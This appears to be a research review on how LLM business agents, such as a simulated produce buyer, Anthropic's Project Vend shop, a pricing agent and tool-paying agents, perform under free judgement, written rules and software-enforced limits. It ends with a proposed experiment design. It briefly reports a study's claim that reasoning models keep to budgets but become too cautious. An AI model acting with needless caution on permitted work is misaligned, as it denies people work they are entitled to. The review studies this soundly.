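The two buying rules look like insurance. Compared with the run-safety version, they improved results by $10,616 in customer-loss quarters and worsened them by $9,346 in normal quarters. If those were the only two types of quarter, the rules would break even only if at least 47% of quarters involved customer loss. Two-thirds of the benchmark's quarters are bad, which favours such rules. The figures are rough because the run-safety version had only two runs per condition, and the overall gain of $2,183 is smaller than its standard error.

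The version with a cost exception let the model drop cover when local prices made it "clearly uneconomic". Covering a single delivery usually loses money because the local price is so high, and the benefit comes later, when the customer keeps ordering. The exception left the model to make a calculation it tended to get wrong, and the model went back to switching cover on and off item by item. Short deliveries rose from 8 kg to 456 kg a quarter and profit fell by $5,689, even though the version without the exception included a failed run.

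### The same advice from day 60

The formula and advice helped in a more controlled test, although they had seemed very harmful over a full quarter. The simulator is deterministic, so replaying an old run's decisions restores the business exactly as it stood on a given morning. Two versions of a prompt can then start with the same stock, cash and customers, and face the same random events.

Adding the formula and advice to Qwen3.8's prompt raised profit by an average of $959, with an error of $332, in runs from 24 such starting points on day 60. The share of runs that beat the frontier model whose quarter they had taken over rose from 8% to 38%.

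The two results needn't conflict. A run that starts on day 60 has only a third as many days in which to fail, and another model has already made the early stocking decisions. The day-60 test is better evidence that the advice could improve buying late in a quarter. The full-quarter test is closer to how a business would use the model, and it includes the harm done when longer instructions lead to longer responses. The same instructions can apparently help or hurt the same model depending on the length of the task.

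### Training from restored mornings

The researchers also used restored mornings for training. They picked days between 60 and 85 in the four training businesses and had the model finish each quarter four times. A run earned a reward of 1 if it made more profit than the original frontier run, and 0 if it didn't or if it failed. Training weighted each run by (*R* − *m*)/*m*, where *R* is its reward and *m* is the average reward of the four. If one run in four earns 1, *m* is 0.25, so that run gets a weight of +3 and each of the others −1. If all four earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that morning.

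Rewarding dollars directly worked badly, for the same reason the penalty distorts the table above. A run that crashed during training counted as a loss of about $65,000, which made three mediocre runs from the same morning look excellent by comparison. Over the first four rounds of training, the share of runs completed fell from 100% to 69% with dollar rewards, while it was 94% with the simpler reward.

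Training adjusted a small set of added weights and did not change the network's design. According to Qwen, the model's developer, Qwen3.8-27B is a dense model that thinks by default, and three out of every four layers use a form of attention with a fixed-size state. This mix of layers makes it a hybrid, like the models in the experiments on recalling and obeying. The trained and untrained versions share these features, so only training can explain a systematic difference between them.

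The trained model's higher average on the development business (+$2,419 against the untrained model's +$1,216) depends on a single failed run. Among completed quarters, with the three conditions weighted equally, the untrained model did better, averaging +$3,279.

### The sealed test

The main comparison used a sixth business that had not been used in training or prompt design. Each version ran for 12 quarters under identical instructions, which included both buying rules, and none failed.

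| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |
| Normal quarters | −$4,748 | −$3,557 |
| Customer-loss quarters | −$2,641 | −$1,578 |
| Supplier-shock quarters | −$10,564 | −$8,352 |
| Times cover was switched off, per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters with every customer covered on the first day | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Quarters losing over $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

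Training made the model keep its commitment to customers more consistently. It doesn't seem to have taught the model anything new about the business, at least on the one point the researchers measured. Before training, the model's thinking included the point that empty shelves hide demand in 85% of cases, and after training it did so in 86%.

In its worst quarter, the untrained model compared the small penalty for a short delivery of onions with the much higher price of covering it, and concluded that it should switch cover off. It then switched it off 31 times in two days. If each counts as a reversal, these make up over 40% of the untrained model's total. Without that quarter, it would still average about 3.5 reversals per quarter.

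The model was also trained with a slightly different rule in its prompt, the version with the cost exception. The firmer wording first appeared in the tests, so the model hadn't simply memorised the sentence it followed there.

The average gain in profit was $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about $700 to a gain of about $3,700. The average also depends heavily on that same worst quarter, in which the untrained model lost $13,913 and the trained model lost $3,182. Without that quarter, the average gain falls to about $650. The drop from three very bad quarters to one could easily be due to chance.

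### Whether the trained model still needed the rules

Neither version ran on the sixth business without the buying rules, so the test measures how closely each version followed the rules. It does not show whether training made the rules more or less helpful.

Two studies tested trained models with and without their rules on household tasks in a text game called ALFWorld. The rules were "skills", written procedures and warnings about common mistakes. *SKILL0* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained with the full set of skills always in the prompt lost 12 to 13 percentage points when the skills were removed. When the researchers instead withdrew the skills gradually during training, and kept the ones that still helped in the prompt longest, the model scored slightly higher without skills (87.9%) than with them (86.3%).

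*PATS* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares two training methods on two sizes of Qwen2.5. SkillRL builds up a library of skills that the model keeps using after training. PATS adds skills while the model is failing and trims them as it improves. The table shows the share of ALFWorld tasks completed.

| Training and size | With skills | Without skills | Uplift | Uplift ÷ headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
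| SkillRL, 1.5 billion | 71.90% | 47.38% | +24.52 | 0.47 |
| SkillRL, 7 billion | 91.43% | 84.76% | +6.67 | 0.44 |
| PATS, 1.5 billion | 79.05% | 80.71% | −1.66 | −0.09 |
| PATS, 7 billion | 90.00% | 89.29% | +0.71 | 0.07 |

After SkillRL, the smaller model seems to depend on its skills almost four times as much as the larger one. Dividing by headroom nearly eliminates the difference, as the headroom hypothesis predicts. Changing the training method had a far larger effect than changing the size. Both methods used the same network at each size, but their skills also differed. The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. On a shopping task, the smaller SkillRL model scored 42% without its skills and 29% with them, though the second figure varied very widely between runs.

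The wholesale buyer's advice stayed in the prompt throughout training, so its training most resembles the method that left Lu's models dependent. Yaron and colleagues' retrained Phi model likewise gained more from its prompt after training than before. The trained buyer may well need its written rules more than the untrained one does.

### A stock cap that did not suit slower suppliers

Both versions lost money on the sixth business, probably in part because of the stock cap. The cap limited each product's stock, including deliveries on the way, to what the model expected to sell before its shop price dropped. For 12 of the 20 products in this business, that price dropped after two days. But the food lasted one to four weeks, and restaurants paid their contract price even after the shop price dropped, so holding it a little longer would have cost less than the rule implied.

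How much stock a buyer needs depends on how long deliveries take. Deb and Krishnan use the standard formula for a restocking target:

*S* = *μL* + *zσ*√*L*

Here *μ* is average demand per period, *σ* is its standard deviation, and *L* is the delivery time plus the wait until the next chance to order. The safety factor *z* is about 1.67 in the simulation. Suppose a product sells 10 kg a day with a standard deviation of 2 kg, and the buyer orders daily. With a one-day supplier, *L* is 2 and the target is about 25 kg. With a two-day supplier, *L* is 3 and the target is about 36 kg. A cap of two days' sales allows 20 kg in both cases, which is about 5 kg too little with the one-day supplier and 16 kg too little with the two-day supplier.

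On the development business, the cheapest supplier and a second supplier could both deliver in one day. When the cheapest supplier became unreliable, the trained model cut that supplier's share of orders from 64% to 47%. On the sixth business, the unreliable supplier was the only one that could deliver in one day, and the dependable suppliers that offered credit took two days. The model recorded in its notes that 15% to 20% of the unreliable supplier's orders were being cancelled, yet that supplier's share rose from 67% to 75%.

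The trained model held an average of 0.89 days of stock, but deliveries took 1.32 days, so it had to buy from the local market to meet its commitment to customers. It did this on 72 of the 90 days and spent $11,868 a quarter, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. The 12 products with the two-day limit accounted for 70% of the trained model's spending at the market. In one note on asparagus, the model decided that a single case was enough and that market purchases could "handle" the rest.

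About $10,600 of this spending was on produce that the model could have bought from wholesalers on credit. At wholesale prices it would have cost about $6,400 less, which is more than the model's average loss of $4,495. This is an upper estimate, because extra stock leads to some markdowns and waste. The emergency purchases also used up cash, and in five of the 12 quarters the business at some point couldn't afford the cover it had promised, so the stock cap undermined the other rule.

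The evidence that the cap caused the loss is circumstantial. Astra worked without it, but Astra is a much stronger model, and Bansal and colleagues offer the cap only as a plausible explanation. The trained model had also practised only from day 60 onwards, so it had never built up stock at the start of a quarter. Rerunning the sixth business without the cap, and with everything else unchanged, would show how much of the loss the cap caused.

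## Procedures requested and limits enforced in shop, pricing and tool-using agents

The wholesale buyer worked under advisory rules, but software enforced its budget cap on orders. Most experiments with business agents test only one or two of the three arrangements (free judgement, advisory rules and enforced limits), so comparing the arrangements usually means comparing different tasks and models too. The main exception is a study of agents that pay for the tools they use, which tested all three on the same tasks.

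### A battery company with no strategy advice

In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) had 34 models use their own judgement to play a business-school teaching simulation. The player runs a battery company for eight years. An established technology brings in 80% of revenue at first, but its sales fall from about year 4. A new technology brings in the other 20% and can grow very quickly, but only after several years of steady research spending. Each year the player forecasts sales, sets prices and divides a small research budget between the two technologies. A player who sells half the forecast or less in any year, or loses money three years in a row, is fired, which ends the game.

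The researchers disguised the names of the company and its products so that models couldn't recall published solutions. They prompted the models only for the year's decisions and didn't state a goal. The score was the average of total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology, each scaled from the worst run to the best.

OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four beat the average total profit of 249 MBA students, which was $62.1 million. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had done much worse than the students, but GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored below the students, as did Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, which came out later in 2025. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made fairly high profits from the old technology, earned very little from the new one, and tended to lose the job early.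 In one run, GPT-5 paused all research on the new technology because of its long lead times.

Release dates don't explain this pattern well, although Allen and McDonald describe it as a decline in the newest models. The versions of o3 and o4-mini they tested are both dated April 16, 2025, and the version of Claude Sonnet 4 is a month newer. Lighter models beat heavier ones at least as clearly as older models beat newer ones. Whether a model reasons doesn't explain the ranking either, because o3, o3-mini and o4-mini are all reasoning models, while GPT-4o, which isn't one, also beat the students.

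Total revenue and new-technology revenue rose and fell together across the models' runs (a correlation of 0.76), so two of the three scoring measures largely rewarded growth. A model that pursued profit well would still score badly, and nobody had told it to pursue anything else. The students had an advantage because their course covered disruptive technologies, which in effect supplied a rule that the models were not given, and they probably expected the new technology to matter.

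The risk of dismissal for poor results also affected the ranking. In a version of the game where players can't lose the job, GPT-5.2 came first and o3-mini did noticeably worse. Cautious pricing had often kept o3-mini in the job, but that gave it little advantage in this version. GPT-5 and o3 still neglected the new technology, so early dismissal wasn't their only problem.

In another condition, the researchers added guidance to the prompt, telling models to maximize revenue from the new technology while keeping existing markets profitable. Average performance across models fell. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly but still trailed the lighter models playing without guidance. Some models that had done well without it, including o3-mini, did significantly worse. They put too much into the new technology, lost their profits and left the game much earlier.

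This is nearly the reverse of Khan's arithmetic result, since here the more capable models gained and a lighter one lost. The result fits the headroom hypothesis better, because the guidance addressed a mistake that GPT-5 was making and o3-mini wasn't. The guidance also didn't specify how much to invest, so a model that already had a reasonable balance could easily invest too much. The evidence is limited, though, because the added sentence changed the goal as well as the advice.

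### Price checks in an office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real shop in the company's offices, run by a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius. Staff asked for products, and Claudius found suppliers and set prices. In the first phase, it quoted low prices, promised quick deliveries and lost money. In the second phase, Anthropic prompted it to check the price and delivery time for each new request with its research tools. It then charged higher prices and promised longer waits, both of which were more realistic. Anthropic counts this among the most impactful changes it made, and compares such procedures to the checklists that stop employees from repeating old mistakes.

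Unlike a spending cap, this procedure required Claudius to gather information but let it choose the price. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from better information, as it did when the network-defence agents received a status summary.

Another change was the addition of an AI manager, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval was required for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the manager approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these gives up an item's full price, while a discount gives up only part of it. Anthropic concludes that the manager wasn't much help and may have been a hindrance. It attributes this to the two agents' shared blind spots, since both ran on the same model. When an employee proposed a contract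 to lock in the price of onions for January, both agents were ready to go ahead until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

One of the manager's stated rules was never to price anything below a 50% margin. A language model applied this apparent limit, and Claudius could ask that model for exceptions that a limit in ordinary software would not have allowed.

The shop did much better in the second phase, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. It is impossible to tell how much of this was due to the price checks, because other things changed too. Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also gave Claudius a customer database, a record of what each item had cost, a web browser and a way to collect payment before ordering, and it rewrote other parts of the prompt. Customers' behavior changed as well, because staff grew tired of haggling.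 The price checks also depended on the new tools, because an agent told to research a price needs the means to do it properly.

Anthropic reports no trial of the same model and tools without the instruction to check, so it is unclear how much the instruction helped, if at all. The newer Claude models might have made many of the checks without it.

### Rule-checking software in a simulated online store

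*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Akarlar, 2025) tested enforced limits more directly. GPT-4o set the price and advertising budget of a simulated online store for 52 weeks in three set-ups. In the first, it worked alone. In the second, software checked each decision against fixed rules and repaired any that broke them. The third, the full system called Chimera, added a module that predicted how a proposed price would affect profit and customers' trust.

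The rules kept the price at least 15% above the unit cost of $50 and no higher than $150. In a week, the price could fall by at most 40% or rise by at most 50%, so if GPT-4o proposed a 60% rise, the software reduced it to 50%. Advertising spending could not exceed $5,000 a week or grow by more than $1,000 a week.

Each set-up ran under three prompts: one to balance profit and trust, one to favour sales volume, and one to favour high profit margins. The table shows the year's profit.

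| Emphasis of the prompt | GPT-4o alone | With rule checker | With rule checker and forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | $1.34 million | $1.69 million | $1.89 million |
| Sales volume | −$99,000 | $658,000 | $1.52 million |
| Profit margin | $1.62 million | $1.69 million | $1.96 million |

The rule checker added $757,000 under the volume prompt and only about $70,000 under the margin prompt. This fits the idea that limits work as insurance, because they added the most where the model's judgement was worst. Told to pursue volume, GPT-4o cut its price to around cost. With the checker in place, it still proposed deep discounts, but the software raised each price to the lowest permitted, about $58, which left a margin of roughly $8 a unit. A price floor prevents disastrous prices but doesn't correct a bad strategy, so an agent that has one keeps charging the minimum. Under the balanced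 prompt, the full system mostly charged between $105 and $125.

The forecasts seem to have supplied what the rules couldn't, though this comparison is less controlled. Akarlar trained the forecasting module on 25,000 simulated episodes, which gave it detailed knowledge of the market that GPT-4o alone lacked and that a real company would struggle to get. The full system's prompt also differed, because it always asked for both profit and trust and required the model to propose three options before choosing one.

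The failure figures are hard to interpret. Akarlar reports that GPT-4o alone priced below cost in 43 of 52 weeks (82.7%) under the volume prompt. Any week of sales below cost must lose money, yet a breakdown of the same run shows only 12 weeks with zero or negative profit. There were no violations with the checker, which makes them impossible. A formal verification program confirmed this by checking 174 million states. That is evidence that the software applies its limits correctly, but not that the limits are good.

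Each result also comes from a single run, at a setting that makes GPT-4o's choices fairly random. Akarlar concludes that architecture, meaning the scaffold, determines how reliable an agent is. GPT-4o was the only language model tested, so the experiment can't show whether a stronger model, or one with a different network design, would need the rule checker less.

### Spending limits on paid tools

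*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared free judgement, a written budget and an enforced budget on the same 765 tasks. Agents solved each task by calling outside services, such as financial data feeds. They had 50 credits per task and 20 tools, each priced at random between 5 and 50 credits a call. Two calls at the average price would cost 55 credits, so agents had to choose tools with some care. A task counted as solved only if the agent stayed within budget.

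| Control | GPT-4.1 mini, within budget | GPT-4.1 mini, solved | GPT-5 nano, within budget | GPT-5 nano, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost information | 34.5% | 19.1% | 24.7% | 18.1% |
| Budget, prices and spending in the prompt | 67.2% | 30.9% | 87.6% | 48.5% |
| Simple blocking | 100% | 44.9% | 100% | 57.2% |
| INTENT (the researchers' remedy) | 100% | 63.8% | 100% | 76.0% |

GPT-4.1 mini overspent on 65.5% of tasks without cost information and on 32.8% with the budget and running total in view. GPT-5 nano still overspent on about an eighth of tasks with that information. As a rough estimate of conflict-following, GPT-4.1 mini stayed within budget on at least half of the tasks where it would otherwise have overspent, and GPT-5 nano on at least 84%. These estimates don't separate obeying the budget from knowing the prices, because the same prompt supplied both.

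Liu and colleagues contrast the two models as reasoning and non-reasoning, and say that more advanced reasoning models comply better but become too cautious. With only one model of each kind, the results can't separate the effect of thinking from the effects of training or size. Both are small models from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about how well the strongest agents keep to a budget.

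The two models started almost level, which makes this a useful test of the headroom hypothesis. The researchers used a search to find that about 82% of the tasks were solvable within budget, so each model had 63 or 64 points to gain. The written budget raised GPT-4.1 mini's score by 11.8 points and GPT-5 nano's by 30.4, so equal headroom didn't lead to equal uplift. However, the low starting scores hid a difference in ability, because a good answer that went over budget counted as a failure. Moving from a written budget to simple blocking helped GPT-4.1 mini more (14.0 points against 8.7), which is expected because it had obeyed the written budget less. Blocking also made the agent try other routes when one became too expensive, so not all of that gain came from the limit.

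One of the failures resembles Claude Haiku's mistakes with the betting rule. An agent had 50 credits to collect four kinds of financial data about Google. After spending 38 on a cash-flow report, it wrote that 12 credits remained and that it would use them to buy the balance sheet. The balance sheet cost 23, as its description stated, so the agent spent 61 credits in total even though it had tracked the limit correctly.

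INTENT, the researchers' remedy, tries to catch such plans before any money is gone:

1. When the agent proposes a paid call, software predicts the rest of its plan, assuming that every call works.
2. A small trained model estimates the chance *p* that each call will return what the agent wants.
3. Agents tend to retry a call until it works, which takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so the software estimates the cost of each step as its price divided by *p*.
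4. It adds up these costs and multiplies the total by a risk setting, here 0.5. If the result exceeds the remaining budget, it blocks the call and shows the agent the estimates.

In the Google task, the cash-flow report had an estimated 35% chance of working, so its expected cost was 38/0.35, or about 109 credits. The agent planned to buy an income statement next for about 11, which brought the total to about 120. Half of that is 60, which is more than 50, so the software blocked the purchase. The agent eventually found another cash-flow source for 9 credits and bought three reports for a total of 43.

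INTENT more than doubled GPT-4.1 mini's score compared with a written budget alone, and raised GPT-5 nano's by 27.5 points. It used 1.7 to 2.4 times as many tokens as an agent with no cost information. Much of the gain again seems to come from the information given to the agent. When the researchers stopped INTENT from looking beyond the next call, it could still warn the agent that a tool was unlikely to work, and GPT-4.1 mini still solved 60.2% of tasks, far more than with simple blocking.

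### Whether agents know what they will spend

To keep to a budget deliberately, an agent needs some idea of the resources the rest of its task will require. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in five models, on tasks that involved fixing software bugs (SWE-bench), answering questions by searching (Search-R1), solving box-pushing puzzles (Sokoban) and managing a warehouse. Each model first carried out its tasks with no budget constraint. The researchers then replayed every run up to each turn and asked the same model either to estimate a range for the resources it would still need or to declare that it could no longer finish within a given limit.

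For each of the first three tasks, the table shows the share the model completed and, for successful runs, how often its range contained the true figure. The warehouse task had no separate measure of success.

| Model | Bugs: fixed | Bugs: range right | Search: solved | Search: range right | Puzzles: solved | Puzzles: range right | Warehouse: range right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% | 30.3% | 75.8% | 23.1% | 56.2% | 46.4% | 35.9% |
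| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 22.3% | 71.1% | 36.5% | 51.6% | 45.1% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% | 23.2% | 53.9% | 20.7% | 39.1% | 8.8% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 44.3% | 68.0% | 21.4% | 35.2% | 36.0% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3% | 6.5% | 35.2% | 0.0% | 7.0% | 10.8% | 17.3% |

Stronger agents were only somewhat better at predicting their spending. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between success and the quality of the estimates, while the 15 pairs of figures in the table give about 0.44. Much of the correlation is due to Qwen3, which completed the fewest tasks and ranked at or near the bottom for estimates in every setting. Among the other four agents, ability was a poor guide to the quality of estimates. For example, GPT-5.2 fixed fewer bugs than the other three but predicted its spending on them best.

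The comparison is a little unfair to Qwen3 because each model had to predict its own behaviour, and some models behave less predictably than others. Qwen3 took 63 turns on an average bug, while Opus took 12, so Qwen3 usually had far more future spending to predict.

When the models wrongly predicted how much they would need, their estimates were mostly too low, and this was true of all five models on all four tasks. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and mostly changed that rating in the last fifth. An agent that always predicts it will finish soon has little reason to economise, which could explain some of the overspending on paid tools. But Lin and colleagues didn't test whether models that predict their spending better also keep to a budget better.

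Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples from the puzzles, and its accuracy at telling feasible tasks from impossible ones rose from 25.5% to about 90%. With reinforcement learning added, its ranges contained the true figure 47% of the time, up from 10.5%. The improvement may be narrower than the accuracy figure suggests. Two other small models reached 73% and 79% accuracy after similar training, but their ranges never contained the true figure. When the researchers tested trained models on a different task, the models kept only 17% to 36% of their score on the original task.

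The models' estimates were still good enough to base an enforced limit on. The researchers calculated that if software had ended each run as soon as the model declared the task impossible, it would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Opus, the strongest agent on all three tasks that had a success rate, would have saved the least, because it declared the task impossible in only 62 of its 169 failed runs.

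## How to test dependence on supplied rules in agents under constraints

A better test than the paid-tools experiment would keep its three arrangements (free judgement, a written limit and an enforced limit) but vary only one feature of the model. A buying agent with limited cash suits this test well, because software can check every order against a spending rule and the simulation records the profit.

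Suppose the agent runs a simulated produce wholesaler for 90 days, starting with $12,000. The rule is to keep at least $3,000 in cash after each morning's wholesale orders, so that the business can afford emergency purchases. Bansal and colleagues' trained buyer might have benefited from this reserve, since its available funds fell as low as $1,177, compared with $4,659 for GPT-6 Astra. The experimenter should first test different reserve sizes with a scripted buyer on some practice businesses, then confirm the best size on others. Otherwise the "correct" rule may suit only the businesses used to choose it, as the produce buyer's stock cap seems to have done.

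### Five rule conditions

| Condition | Text added to the prompt | Enforced by software |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | None | No |
| Correct rule | Keep at least $3,000 in cash after each morning's orders | No |
| Wrong rule | Keep at least $10,000 in cash after each morning's orders | No |
| Irrelevant text | Keep at least 3,000 sheets of paper after each morning's printing | No |
| Enforced rule | Keep at least $3,000 in cash after each morning's orders | Yes |

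Runs with no rule are the baseline for uplift, so uplift includes any effect of having one more instruction in the prompt. Comparing runs given the correct rule with runs given the irrelevant text removes that effect and leaves the contribution of the rule's content.

A deliberately wrong rule can measure deference. If an agent is told to keep a $10,000 cash reserve and does so while its shelves are empty, it is almost certainly obeying the rule rather than just being prudent. The reserve has to be one the agent wouldn't keep without the rule. A $200 reserve would also be wrong, but an agent that ignored the rule would usually have that much cash anyway.

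In a small test reported in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps. It succeeded on 23% with no written skills, 40% with useful ones and 20% with harmful ones. The small loss from harmful skills doesn't show that the model resisted them, because it already failed 77% of the tasks without any skills and may have followed the harmful ones mostly on tasks it would have failed anyway. A test can show the damage from wrong rules only if the agent does reasonably well without them.

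In the enforced condition, the agent reads the correct rule and software rejects any order that would break it. The agent still reads the rule so that enforcement is the only difference from the condition with the written rule alone. The extra gain over that condition shows how much the agent was losing by ignoring or misapplying the rule. The software should log every order it rejects.

### Changing one thing about the model

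Each condition then runs on two versions of a model, A and B, that differ in only one factor. In the table below, a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at some stage of its training.

| Factor | Versions to compare | Main complication |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | One model with thinking on and off | Long thinking can use up the length limit |
| Training | Checkpoints from before and after reasoning training | Both must be able to use the business's tools |
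| Size | Two sizes from one family | Developers may train a small model on a larger one's output |
| Network architecture | Different networks trained on the same data | Few such pairs exist |

The best available pair for testing network architecture is probably Olmo 3 7B, a transformer, and the hybrid model based on it. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three-quarters of the transformer's attention layers with layers that keep a fixed-size state. The two models have 6.8 billion and 7.0 billion parameters, and their training was similar but not identical. One difference is the method for handling long inputs. On a test with inputs of 64,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scored 70.9% and the released hybrid 85.0%, but a hybrid that used Olmo 3's method scored 76.9%. More than half of the gap therefore came from the change of method, so the buying experiment should use the hybrid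 with Olmo 3's method. It would probably also need a simpler business, since models this small might not get through 90 days of buying.

Comparing two commercial models would not isolate the effect of any of the four factors. In *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026), written skills raised GPT-5.5's success rate by 26.7 to 36.0 percentage points and DeepSeek V4-Flash's by 18.0 to 26.0. GPT-5.5 gained roughly nine points more. The difference could be nine points from training, or 15 from training and minus six from size, or any other combination that adds up to nine. More runs would measure the difference more precisely but wouldn't show how much each factor contributed.

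### The difference in differences

The quantity to estimate is the difference between the two uplifts, which statisticians call an interaction:

(A with rule − A without rule) − (B with rule − B without rule)

Here is an invented example in which A thinks, B doesn't, and the best attainable profit is $8,000.

| Version | Without rule | With rule | Uplift | Headroom | Uplift ÷ headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
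| A (thinking on) | $5,000 | $7,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 | 0.67 |
| B (thinking off) | $2,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 | 0.50 |

The interaction is $2,000 − $3,000 = −$1,000, so the rule adds $1,000 less profit when the model thinks. But A recovered two-thirds of the profit it had been missing and B only half, so A gained more as a share of headroom. A firm deciding whether to write the rule would care about the dollar gain. To test whether thinking changes how well a model uses a rule, the two versions need to earn the same profit without the rule.

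One way to do that is to give A a harder business, perhaps with less reliable suppliers, where it also earns $2,000 without the rule and could earn at most $8,000. If A then earns $5,600 with the rule, its uplift is $3,600 and the interaction becomes +$600. The change of sign would mean that A gained less on the original business because it had less headroom there.

Matching can go wrong in two ways. The rule might be worth more on the harder business, which the experimenter can check by running the scripted buyer on both businesses, with and without the reserve. Luck can also make a business look harder than it is, so the experimenter should measure uplift on new runs, not the ones used to choose the businesses. Ideally, the experimenter would run both versions at several levels of difficulty, to compare them on identical businesses as well as at equal unaided profit.

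### Why irrelevant text needs its own condition

Chan (2026) found in *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that even scrambled text may change a game's outcome. Seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 played rival states in a version of the board game Diplomacy set in ancient China. Only the prompt for Han, the weakest state, varied. Before each turn, Han received either a general prompt to reflect, a passage from the I Ching (a Chinese divination text), a spread of Tarot cards, or an I Ching passage with its English commentary scrambled. Han never won, but the winners differed between prompts.

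| Han's prompt | Games | Yan won | Qin won | Qi won | Chu won | Other result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General reflection | 11 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| I Ching | 10 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Tarot | 10 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Scrambled I Ching | 10 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 3 |

Qin won five games with Tarot, but scrambled text was followed by at least as large a change: Qi won five games out of 10 instead of none out of 11 (p = 0.012). If Chan had compared only Tarot with general reflection, Qin's wins might have looked like a result of the cards' advice.

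The sample is small, with 41 games in these four conditions and 61 in all. The evidence is also weaker than the p-value suggests, because the agents carried memories from one game to the next, which makes each condition one long campaign rather than 10 independent games. Campaigns can differ a lot by chance. Across four I Ching campaigns, the share of games in which Chu invaded Qin's home territory ranged from 40% to 100%. The scrambled text also kept some meaning. It included the passage's title, and the Chinese judgment often stayed intact because the program shuffled words separated by spaces, which classical Chinese doesn't use. In the buying experiment, each run should therefore start with an empty notebook, and the irrelevant text should be unrelated to the business.

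Chan's other 20 games show why it helps to cross two factors instead of testing each alone. Han could receive the I Ching before each turn, when reflecting between games, or both. Five of 10 games ended in stalemate when Han received it only before turns, and six of 10 when Han received it only during reflection. No game ended in stalemate with both or neither. The interaction in the stalemate rate is (0 − 0.6) − (0.5 − 0) = −1.1. Someone who tested each addition alone would have expected frequent stalemates from the combination. Each of these conditions was also a single campaign, so the exact figure shouldn't be relied on heavily.

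Larger experiments have found that irrelevant text can produce much of the apparent effect of supplied instructions. In *SkillCenter*, Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave four models written skills for programming and data tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 87% of 1,979 tasks without skills, 83% with skills retrieved by keyword and 84% with irrelevant skills of similar length, so most of the drop came from the extra text. Other tasks depended on arbitrary conventions explained only in the right skill, and the four models solved none of these without it and 72% to 100% with it. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) reports pass rates of 68.3% with no skills, 67.5% with data-science skills and 66.9% with guidance about office supplies. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

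Extra text may affect A and B differently. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, Ovcharov (2026) replaced the worked examples in prompts for 12 open models with random text of the same length. The random text shifted the model's internal state 11% as much as the examples did in Qwen3 32B and 79% as much in Llama 3.3 70B. These figures concern internal states, not decisions, and random text differs from an ordinary instruction in more than meaning. Still, they are a good reason to run the irrelevant text on both versions and to calculate a second interaction, using the irrelevant-text condition in place of the no-rule condition.

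### How many runs

The interaction combines four average profits. If profit varies between runs with a standard deviation of σ, and each average comes from *n* independent runs, the variance of each average is σ²/*n*. The four variances add, so the standard error of the interaction is 2σ/√*n*.

A realistic σ is $2,800, roughly the variation among quarters of the same type in Bansal and colleagues' final test. With *n* runs per cell, where a cell is one version of the model under one condition, the standard error of the interaction is 2 × 2,800/√*n*. To have an 80% chance of being detected at the 5% significance level, an interaction must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for power). Detecting a $1,000 interaction therefore requires a standard error of about $357, which takes (5,600/357)², or about 246, runs per cell. With 50 runs per cell, the usual number in Bogdanov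 and colleagues' network-defence experiment, the smallest reliably detectable interaction would be about $2,200.

Two versions and five conditions make ten cells, which at 246 runs each comes to 2,460 runs. Bansal and colleagues give an average cost per quarter of $213 for GPT-6 Astra and $1 for Claude Haiku 5.5, so the whole experiment could cost from about $2,500 to $524,000, depending on the model. The runs in each cell should cover several businesses, for example 41 runs on each of six. Even with many runs on each, six businesses are a small sample for predicting the result on a seventh.

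Replaying each condition from the same mornings, as in the produce buyer's day-60 test, can reduce the number of runs needed, because luck that affects every condition cancels out. If results from the same starting point have a correlation of ρ, the standard error falls to 2σ√(1 − ρ)/√*n*. With ρ = 0.8, the experiment would need about 49 starting points instead of 246 independent runs per cell.

The saving may be smaller in practice. The day-60 test used 24 mornings to measure an uplift, with an error of $332. At that precision, detecting a $1,000 interaction would take about 42 starting points. But those runs covered only the last 30 days, and a $1,000 effect that built up evenly over a quarter would be about $333 in a month. Detecting that would take about 374 starting points. Each run lasts a third as long, so this equals about 125 full quarters per cell, which is still half the original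 amount of simulation. Starting at day 60 would also miss any effect of the rule on the first 60 days.

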